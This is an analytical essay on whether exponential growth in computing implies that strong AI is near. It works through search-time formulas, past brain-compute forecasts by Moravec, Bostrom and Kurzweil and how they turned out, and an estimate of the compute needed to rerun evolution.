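# Do exponential trends in computing imply that strong AI is near?

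## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Since the middle of the twentieth century, computers have become exponentially faster and cheaper. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period, which means that it doubles at a fixed interval, called its doubling time. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) judged that the law had held with reasonable accuracy since 1975, and added that computations per joule of energy had doubled every 19 months since the 1950s.

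Strong AI is an AI system, or set of systems, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Many people have inferred from exponential trends in computing that it is near. Others accept the trends but reject the inference, because making a computer faster does not produce the program that would make it intelligent.

Many writers call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Philosophers often use "strong AI" to mean the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, but the dispute about when AGI might arrive does not depend on that thesis. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets the thesis aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. He reasons that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

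### The premise that the inference leaves out

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) set out an argument that they attributed to several prominent AI researchers and commentators. The first premise is that exponential improvement in hardware will make more processing power than the human brain has cheap within several decades. The second is that someone will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades after that. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

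Moore's law supports the first premise but is irrelevant to the second, which is the source of the "two decades" figure. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the same work, Sandberg (2010) called the hardware premise "pretty plausible" and noted that critics usually attack the step from hardware to software.

Proponents have tended simply to assert that software will keep pace with hardware. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, traced the optimism of the time to a belief that a single computer would match the brain's raw power in 20 to 30 years and that software "will not lag far behind". Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, projected computers at least a million times faster by 2031, asked whether theory and practical software would keep up, and answered, "We are convinced they will". His reason was recent theoretical work on optimal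 rational agents, but he conceded that it did not yet translate into feasible methods.

Some recent versions of the argument extrapolate ability instead of hardware. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) assumes that AI capabilities double every seven months. At that rate they more than triple each year, and systems in 2030 would be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, a language model from 2023. This approach avoids the gap between hardware and software, but the figure of 5,000 depends on the unit of capability. As Walsh points out, growth that is exponential on one scale of intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic one. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Estimating a date from either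 curve also requires specifying how far up the scale strong AI lies.

So the inference needs a further premise, that more computing brings success closer at a known rate. Chalmers rejected this premise in 2010, arguing that the biggest bottleneck was software, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that hardware extrapolation was therefore "not a good guide". The premise has since gained a good deal of support. Epoch AI reports that training systems with more computing, power and data has consistently produced better performance. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes an even tighter regularity. The pretraining loss of a language model measures how well it compresses text after its first stage of training, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that researchers can use it to forecast a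 model's strength at that stage. The premise is roughly true if success means only greater strength at that stage, but a smooth trend in the loss does not show which value, if any, would amount to strong AI.

### Hardware, algorithms and attempts

Hardware growth can refer to several quantities, which grow at different rates. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. For frontier language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Most of that growth comes from higher spending, because training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and cheaper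 computation accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.4. Extrapolating training compute therefore means extrapolating budgets as well as chip improvements.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less computing. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a statistical analysis of frontier models, estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A later Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and argues that much of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent rise in AI capability to better algorithms. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！* (2026),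 he said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some with leading capabilities, each took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train.

Researchers multiply growth in computing power by growth in algorithmic efficiency to get growth in "effective compute". They measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computing power two methods need to reach the same capability, which nobody can yet do for strong AI.

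An attempt is one try at a solution that can succeed or fail. It may be a single experiment, a training run or a decade spent on a research programme, so any calculation must first specify what counts as one attempt. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress in these terms, with researchers thinking of ideas and writing code to test them, and computers running the tests. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected superhuman machines within thirty years, and also thought, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that devising the software would involve "lots of false starts and experimentation".

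A systematic method, by contrast, is a procedure that people know in advance will reach the goal given enough resources. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gives the example of providing every child with a laptop. That is hard, but anyone can estimate its cost because it consists of doing a known thing many times. He contrasts it with fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in number theory and machine superintelligence, whose difficulty he thinks people do not know even to an order of magnitude. In his model, each problem stays wholly unsolved until the resources put into it reach a threshold, called the search difficulty, which can be measured in attempts or computing. He adds that progress on parts of a problem is weaker evidence of its search difficulty than one would hope, since a single remaining sub-question may carry nearly all the difficulty.

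### How long a growing search takes

Suppose that researchers make a attempts a year at the start and that the rate grows continuously at a rate g. After t years they are making a·e^(gt) attempts a year. Adding these up from the start to year T gives the total number of attempts so far:

(a/g)(e^(gT) − 1)

If success takes N attempts, setting this total equal to N and solving for T gives the length of the search:

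T = (1/g) ln(1 + gN/a)

The physicist Albert Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, derived the same formula to find when a finite stock of fuel runs out if consumption grows exponentially. Here the stock is the number of failures that researchers must get through. The growth rate g equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time, so a doubling time of two years gives g = 0.347 per year.

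With a = 1,000 attempts a year at the start, the formula gives these times:

| Attempts needed | Years at a constant 1,000 a year | Years if the rate doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 1 | 0.9 |
| One million | 1,000 | 17 |
| One billion | 1 million | 37 |
| One trillion | 1 billion | 57 |

The right-hand column shows why people are right to be impressed by exponential trends. With growth, a search that would otherwise take a billion years could finish within a young researcher's lifetime. As long as the growth lasts, any fixed number of attempts becomes feasible before very long.

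In the same column, each further factor of ten in N adds about 6.6 years. Someone who cannot tell whether the search needs a million attempts or a trillion is therefore left with a range of about forty years for the date. Exponential growth turns uncertainty about orders of magnitude into uncertainty about decades. That is a great improvement, but it does little to settle whether strong AI is near, because people who disagree about that disagree by decades.

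The time needed for each factor of ten depends only on the growth rate, g. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but doesn't make anyone suddenly rich. At that rate, a million attempts would take about 240 years. A factor of ten takes 5.6 years at the growth rate of chip performance per dollar, and less than a year and a half at the growth rate of training compute. The last figure overstates how quickly attempts accumulate, because developers have used much of the extra training compute to make single runs bigger, which may improve the attempts but doesn't increase their number.

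If the rate of attempts in a search doubles every two years, about half of all attempts fall in the last two years before success, and about nine-tenths fall in the last 6.6 years. To an outside observer, such a search therefore seems to be making no progress for most of its length.

The formula also treats N as fixed, which critics of the inference doubt. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) objected that processing power is not the only thing that "scales impressively", since the problems that processors have to solve do too. If each bit added to a problem doubles the search, doubling the computing power lets a processor handle only one more bit.

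### Adding chance

Nobody knows N in advance, and most research has no fixed N. A simple way to model this is to assume that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p. The chance of exactly k failures before the first success is then (1−p)^k · p, and the expected number of failures is (1−p)/p. If p is one in a million, researchers should expect 999,999 failures.

The actual number of attempts needed may be far from the expected number. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the standard deviation is √(1−p)/p, which for small p is almost equal to the expected number. When p is one in a million, there is about a 5% chance of success within the first 51,000 attempts and about a 5% chance of no success after three million.

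Growth in the rate of attempts, though, narrows this spread when it is measured in years. In the example, the two extremes fall about 8.5 and 20 years after the start. For long searches, the date of the breakthrough has a standard deviation of about 3.7 years, whether p is one in a million or one in a trillion. (The figure is π/√6, the standard deviation of the logarithm of an exponentially distributed number, divided by g.) The hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the breakthrough happens given that it has not happened yet, rises with the rate of attempts. With p at one in a million, it starts at 0.1% a year and reaches about 35% a year after 17 years.

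So if p were known, luck alone would move the date by a few years, and an exponential trend would be a respectable forecasting tool. Not knowing p adds much more uncertainty. Someone might consider every order of magnitude between one in a million and one in a trillion equally plausible for p. That spread of belief before seeing the evidence is called a prior, and people disagree about which prior to choose. This one gives the date a standard deviation of 11.5 years, even without the effect of luck.

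Real attempts are not independent either. Researchers learn from failures where not to look, which raises p as the search goes on. They also tend to use up the easy ideas first, which lowers p. Walsh thinks AI systems have mostly shown this second pattern, with quick early gains followed by great difficulty. If a whole approach cannot work, p is zero for every attempt within it, whatever the growth rate.

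### Steps that faster hardware does not speed up

The calculation so far assumes that the number of attempts grows as fast as the hardware, which holds only if an attempt needs nothing but computing. Suppose each attempt takes a year, with one month of thinking and eleven of computing. Doubling the speed of the hardware cuts the attempt to six and a half months, and hardware eleven times as fast cuts it to two months. However fast the hardware gets, the month of thinking remains, so the speed-up can never exceed twelvefold. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law and usually apply it to programs with a part that extra processors cannot share.

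If a thousand teams work this way, making 1,000 attempts in the first year as before, and computing speed doubles every two years, the rate levels off at 12,000 attempts a year even though the hardware keeps improving exponentially. A million attempts then take about 90 years instead of 17, and a trillion take more than 80 million years instead of 57.

More teams would raise the ceiling, but perhaps not by much. In 2010 Sandberg suspected that AI lacked insights that must come in sequence, each depending on the results of the last experiment, and he doubted that 10,000 people researching for one year could beat 1,000 people researching for ten. His evidence was that hardware capacity had risen a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. A serial bottleneck would explain this, but a very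 large N would explain it equally well, because in the worked example any search that needs more than about three billion attempts would still be unfinished after forty years of doubling. Sandberg also granted that better hardware had brought striking gains in some fields, including chess and computer vision.

The limit need not be so strict. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45. If the number of researchers is fixed, every doubling of computing still raises progress, but by only 37%. If attempts followed the same rule, a million of them would take about 32 years, and each further factor of ten would take nearly 15 years instead of 6.6. The true relation may lie anywhere between this rule and the strict limit of the twelvefold example, and forecasts depend heavily on where it lies.

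The same accounting applies when the human part of the work gets faster. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on how much AI tools help the companies that build them, engineers who work 1.6 times as fast make overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and experiments also need computing.

### Four questions for every case

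Whether an exponential trend in computing means that a breakthrough is near therefore depends on facts beyond the trend itself. We can ask about each of these facts both for a forecast of strong AI and for a problem that computers have since solved.

1. Was a method known? With a systematic method, T is a schedule. Without one it describes a search of unknown length.
2. How hard was the search, in attempts or in computing, and did faster hardware speed up every step of it?
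3. How many attempts failed first? Failures are the main evidence about p, provided that someone counted them.
4. Did anyone foresee the date? The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote in 2011, in a passage that *Existential risk from AI* quotes, that truly significant conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". If they are right, even a good estimate of the first three answers will not yield a reliable date.

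## Forecasts from computers matching the brain

The human brain is the only known example of human-level general intelligence, so it is an obvious benchmark. Someone who can estimate how much computing a brain does can extrapolate the hardware trend to the year when a machine will do as much. Between 1988 and 2006, Hans Moravec, Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber published forecasts of this kind. None of them thought hardware alone would be enough, and they disagreed most about where the software would come from.

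### Moravec's calculation

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started his calculation from the retina because robot vision programs already did a similar job. His 1998 version has three steps.

1. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. It processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
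2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about 10^9 instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does a similar amount of work for its size, matching the whole brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate comes to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

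The third step is the weak one. Engineers could estimate how much computing power it would take to do the retina's work because they knew what the retina computes, but nobody had that knowledge of the regions that people use to plan or reason.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, or 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, which is a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third might have seemed plausible too if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much computing.

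Moravec's date also depended on the price of the hardware. He thought the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power and that their successors would pass it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

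The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. An individual AI program in 1998 typically had about 5 × 10^8 instructions a second, so it needed 200,000 times as much computing power to match the brain, or nearly 18 doublings. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in power every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1998, those three rates give forecast dates of 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively.

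The estimate of the brain's computing power matters less. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that by about 2010. Ten years later his estimate was ten times as high, yet he expected supercomputers to reach it slightly earlier, because hardware had sped up in the meantime.

### Other estimates, similar dates

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as his lower figure and estimated an upper one from the brain's signals. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses (connections) each, about 100 signals a second across each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations a second. He thought the true figure might be much lower, because many neurons fire together and so carry redundant signals.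 The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If their speed doubled every 12 or 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain would take 2 × 10^16 calculations a second in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). For the later figure he added two estimates to Moravec's. A working model of how people locate sounds needed 10^11 calculations a second for at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which scales up to about 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, scaled up to 10^15. Kurzweil took the agreement between the estimates as support and chose 10^16 to be conservative. But these estimates have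 the same weakness as the one based on the retina, since they all extrapolate from regions that researchers already knew how to imitate.

Kurzweil's trend was steeper than an ordinary exponential. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that the rate of change in evolving systems, including technology, itself tends to rise exponentially. When one technology nears its limits, he argued, people invent another, as they moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He also gave a simple model. Let W be what people know about designing and building computers, and V the computing power that a given sum buys. If V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, then

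dW/dt = cW

and both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, c rises with time, and the result is growth faster than any simple exponential. W covers only knowledge about computers, so nothing in the model describes how fast people learn to write intelligent programs.

Because this trend was so steep, Kurzweil was not very worried about errors in his brain estimate. He calculated that if the estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, the delay would be only about eight years, and if it were too low by a factor of a billion, about 21 years. At Epoch AI's recent rate for chip performance per dollar, the delays would be 17 and 51 years.

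Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on neural networks for decades, assumed in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that computers become 1,000 times faster each decade. He expected some computers to match brains in raw power by 2015. In the companion paper, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, he put the supercomputers of the time at about 1% of a brain and expected many computers to exceed brains by around 2020.

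| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations a second) | Trend assumed | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | doubling about every two years | supercomputers by about 2010 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | doubling every 12 months at the latest rate, more slowly before | cheap machines in the 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower | 10^14 | doubling every 12 or 18 months | supercomputers in 2004–2008 |
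| Bostrom, 1998, upper | 10^17 | doubling every 12 or 18 months | supercomputers in 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | faster than exponential | a supercomputer in 2009, a $4,000 machine in 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | faster than exponential | supercomputers in the early 2010s, a $1,000 machine by about 2020 |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | about 3 × 10^16 (implied by the 1%) | 1,000-fold a decade | some computers by 2015, many by about 2020 |

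Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000, but the forecast dates for supercomputers to match it all fall within twenty years of each other. The forecasts are also not independent, since Bostrom and Kurzweil both drew on Moravec's estimate from the retina, and Schmidhuber cited Moravec and Kurzweil.

Schmidhuber had a second argument, which didn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power. He listed the turning points of 40,000 years of history, found that each interval was about half as long as the one before, and noted that the series converged around 2040. He also questioned this argument himself. He pointed out that a historian in 1525 could have predicted the end of history for about 1540, based on printing (about 1444), Columbus's voyage (48 years later) and the Reformation (another 24 years on). The pattern may arise because people remember recent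 events in more detail. Schmidhuber added that he was born in 1963, wanted to see the convergence himself and might have picked patterns that suited that wish. Kurzweil had a personal stake too. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces his interest in future technology to his father's early death and his hope of bringing him back. These motives don't make either forecast wrong, but they are a reason to check the arithmetic.

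### Where the software would come from

Moravec thought that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get better hardware. He argued that AI had made little progress while computers improved enormously because AI researchers did not have those computers. From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but budgets shrank and more groups shared them, so a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. Once AI programs had more computing power, machines began to read text and recognise speech. This also partly explains the gap between hardware and AI progress that puzzled Sandberg, but only for the years before 1990.

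Moravec expected programs to change as machines got faster. At a million instructions a second, the best vision programs were carefully handmade. At a hundred million, programs that adjusted themselves to examples did better than overburdened programmers could. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones in robots, to learn from big collections of data and pass the results on to any number of cheaper machines. Even chess, his best case for raw speed, had taken a handful of good ideas, which researchers found by trying many.

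Bostrom thought a machine could learn much as a child does if researchers knew the brain's learning rules and initial structure. His evidence was that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems flexible. In newborn ferrets, for example, researchers had redirected signals from the eyes to the hearing region, which then became sensitive to visual features. If experience mostly shapes the cortex, researchers need to discover fairly little before a machine can learn the rest. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years, or about 2012.

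In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto*, Kurzweil agreed that powerful enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and said there was a "specific game plan" for the rest. He argued that brain scanning was improving exponentially in speed, cost and detail, doubling every year. He called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. Engineers would then extract the methods each region uses and run them on faster hardware. They would not have to program intelligence line by line, because self-organising methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms can produce complicated behaviour that their designers never specified. He did not think copying the brain was the only route.

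In his 2005 book, Kurzweil allowed about a decade to develop the software after 2020, when he expected $1,000 of hardware to match the brain. That fits the date of 2029 that he has given for human-level intelligence since 1999. But it does not follow from his estimate, in his reply to Lanier, that programmers' productivity doubled every six years. If the search for the right program sped up only at that rate, each further tenfold increase in its difficulty would take about twenty years to overcome.

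Schmidhuber expected the theory of optimal agents to merge with practical learning methods and produce programs that surpass most people in many commercially useful fields, though not in everything. But he attributed much of the practical progress of the 1990s and early 2000s to faster hardware and saw few if any fundamental breakthroughs in algorithms.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen and Mark Greaves challenged the part of Kurzweil's plan that depended on neuroscience. A computer has billions of identical transistors, they wrote, but evolution and experience have shaped each structure in the brain separately for its own task. Each advance therefore reveals more detail that researchers must explain, and requires more specialised knowledge. They concluded that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", and called this the complexity brake. The economist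 Arnold Kling quotes the passage in *The Complexity Brake*. Faster scanners wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers lack theories, which scans don't supply.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), an analysis by a research group that studies AI forecasts, breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into three routes to the software for strong AI. Researchers could understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it from scans, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. They thought duplication would fail because a scan doesn't show how the brain's parts behave. They also thought AI research was far from the goal and not improving exponentially.

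They may well have been right that neuroscience is slow, but AI Impacts objects that nobody can tell whether slow progress will fall short by a particular year without comparable measures of past progress and remaining distance. Understanding also does not always get harder. One of Kling's readers replied that the world had seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another answered that Newton had revealed complexity nobody had suspected. Kling thought the brake also applied to cancer and macroeconomics.

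Kurzweil (2011) replied within a week or so in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only an essay from 2001. In the book, Kurzweil does answer the claim that every structure is different, starting from the size of the genome. He had estimated in *One Half an Argument* that the genome holds 23 million bytes of useful information after removing repetition, and in the book he gave 30 to 100 million. Either figure is far too small to specify 100 trillion connections one by one, so the genome must describe processes that start partly at random and then organise themselves. The basic wiring of the cerebellum, for instance, appears once in the genome and billions of times in the brain.

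The genome's small size is a good argument against the idea that researchers must decode every circuit separately, but it is a weaker argument about dates. Allen and Greaves had said that experience also shapes the brain, so the finished organ can contain far more detail than the genome does. Even a short description may be hard to find, because 23 million bytes, or 184 million bits, allow 2^184,000,000 different sequences. The genome's size limits how long the description has to be, but is little help in estimating how many attempts researchers will need to find one that works.

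### Human level without runaway growth

Allen and Greaves argued against a singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow. Kurzweil predicted human-level machines in 2029 and a singularity in 2045. Someone can reject the singularity and still expect strong AI, but readers often treat an objection to the 2045 date as an objection to the 2029 date.

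In 2016, Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years (about 2046 to 2056), but argued that runaway growth would probably not follow. He argued that speed alone would not produce it, because a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. He also distinguished skill at a task from skill at getting better at tasks. Neural networks, for example, had become much better at recognising speech, but people still had to improve their learning methods. Even endless self-improvement might amount to little. If the first redesign adds half of the machine's original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence never reaches double the original level.

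Most of these points have no bearing on the date of strong AI. The dog example is a valid objection to inferring intelligence from processing speed, but it has less force once a machine has reached human level. Bostrom noted that such a machine would think twice as fast after the next doubling of hardware, and a researcher who thinks twice as fast gets more done. Walsh's speech recognition example is also dated, since engineers now use AI tools to develop better AI, though the effect on the overall pace of progress has been modest so far.

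### How the forecasts turned out

Supercomputers passed the estimates of the brain's computing power roughly when forecast. The years below are when a machine first exceeded each estimate on Linpack, the standard speed test for supercomputers.

| Brain estimate | Machine | Year passed | Year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Earth Simulator | 2002 | about 2010 (Moravec, 1988) |
| 10^14 | Blue Gene/L | 2005 | 2004–2008 (Bostrom) |
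| 10^16 | K computer | 2011 | early 2010s (Kurzweil, 2005) |
| 2 × 10^16 | Tianhe-2 | 2013 | 2009 (Kurzweil, 1999) |
| 10^17 | Summit | 2018 | 2015–2024 (Bostrom) |

Nothing special happened in AI at any of these crossings. When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure, Bostrom wrote in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He wrote much the same in 2008, and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half. In 2018 programs could beat the best human players at Go and label photographs well, but none could reliably write a working program from a description. Hardware that matched the brain was therefore not sufficient for strong AI, as all the forecasters had said. It is harder to tell whether such hardware is necessary, because the estimates span four orders of magnitude, and strong AI that arrived after computers had passed them all would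 be compatible with any of them.

Forecasts of when hardware matching the brain would become cheap have a mixed record. In 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card that performs about 10^14 ordinary arithmetic operations a second and has a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. This matches Moravec's forecast that hardware with the brain's computing power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Kurzweil expected a hundred times as much computing power for $1,000 by about 2020, and the card falls short of that even with the less precise arithmetic that suits neural networks.

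Moravec's forecast of the 2020s for AI itself looks good as of late 2026. AI systems now converse fluently and outdo most experts in parts of mathematics and programming, although they cannot yet do virtually every cognitive task as well as a human. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 could still prove right, and it seems far more plausible than it did when Allen and Greaves dismissed his timetable. Walsh's range of dates now looks too late.

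Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience by about 2012, and Kurzweil expected it to come from detailed models of brain regions. Today's leading systems came from neither. Developers train large neural networks on huge collections of data using backpropagation, a method Bostrom had set aside because it seemed to work only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Kurzweil came closer with the other half of his plan, which was to use self-organising methods. Allen and Greaves argued that nobody could create the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. The complexity brake may be real, but it may have mattered little because engineers found a way to build capable systems without that understanding.

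Moravec's reasons also held up best, though not all of them did. Learning from examples took over as computers grew, and companies train models on large machines and then run copies elsewhere. But this copying undermines his reason for choosing the price of $1,000. He thought nobody would spend a fortune on hardware to make one artificial person, but a company that can copy a trained model millions of times has good reason to spend even more on the original. Where computing has limited progress, it has mostly been the computing for training, which his brain estimate does not measure. Later forecasts from "biological anchors", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticised, try to estimate it. Cheap machines reached Moravec's figure at about the time AI became impressive, but the AI came from data centres that cost billions of dollars.

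## Evolution as an upper bound on the search

Estimates of the brain's computing power leave out the computing needed to find the program that runs on it. Evolution found such a program at least once, by blind variation and selection, with no understanding of intelligence. Programmers who reran evolution on a computer wouldn't need that understanding either, so a rerun is a possible answer to Allen and Greaves. If a rerun would succeed and someone can work out how much computing it would take, that amount is an upper bound on the search, because engineers could fall back on the rerun if every cleverer idea failed.

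*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes this argument from a looser one, which it finds in Moravec and Chalmers. The looser argument holds that a problem blind evolution solved cannot be extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it before long. Moravec compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't imply a date, and it relies on an assumption about engineers' skill that evolution's success cannot establish. The stricter argument holds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. If so, evolution would be a systematic method for producing AI, and one could use the trend in computing to estimate when it will become feasible.

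### The cost of a rerun

Shulman and Bostrom start their estimate with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because programmers can skip most of what came before. Computers run on electricity, for example, so programmers don't have to re-evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy. Testing candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a brain means running it, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of organisms.

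1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, they have 10^24 in total.
2. Other animals might raise the total to 10^25. Humans barely affect it, since all the people alive before agriculture had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. The most detailed models take about 10^10, and models that lump neurons together might need only one per neuron.
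4. To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the computer would have to run for a year at between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure follows from these factors, but the lower one seems to be a mistake, because even the least demanding neuron model gives 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. After a century of improvement at that rate, the fastest supercomputer would just reach 10^31, which is short of the corrected 10^34.

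Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a simpler estimate of the total in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She reasoned that the average ancestor was tiny, because small worms called nematodes have always vastly outnumbered animals with large brains. She assumed a population of 10^21 animals, each doing 10^4 FLOP a second, which makes 10^25 FLOP a second. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Multiplying that time by the rate gives 10^41 FLOP.

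A year at Shulman and Bostrom's corrected minimum of 10^34 operations a second comes to 3 × 10^41 operations, so the two estimates agree well at that level of detail. The most detailed neuron model would require ten billion times as much computation. Cotra cautioned that she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other in her report.

Neither total includes the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment, which already existed for evolution. If the simulated environment got as much computing as the brains, the total would only double, but each square metre of the Earth's surface would have just 2 × 10^10 operations a second. That might be enough for the physics of a video game, but not for chemistry. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that realism would help much, and think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

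Shulman and Bostrom also expect other large reductions in the computation the search would need. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, which uses energy and delays maturity, and much of it acted on the competition between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. A programmer could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

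### From operations to dates

Frontier training runs in 2026 use roughly 10^26 FLOP, which leaves a gap of 15 powers of ten to Cotra's figure.

| Growth in computing | Years per power of ten | Years to 10^41 FLOP | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 | 100 | 2126 |
| Doubling every 1.7 years (recent chip performance per dollar) | 5.6 | 85 | 2111 |
| 4.5-fold a year | 1.5 | 23 | 2049 |
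| Fivefold a year (recent training compute) | 1.4 | 21 | 2047 |

The familiar two-year doubling is slightly slower than the recent trend in chips, and 4.5-fold growth is slightly slower than the recent trend in training runs.

The two faster rates cannot last, because they depend on spending that rises 3.5-fold a year. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, twenty-one more years of such growth would raise the cost above $10^19, at least a hundred thousand times what the world economy produces in a year. If spending instead stopped rising at $1 trillion a run, it would reach that limit in about seven years, with runs of around 10^31 FLOP. The remaining factor of 10^10 would have to come from cheaper chips and would take another 56 years, which puts the rerun of evolution at about 2090.

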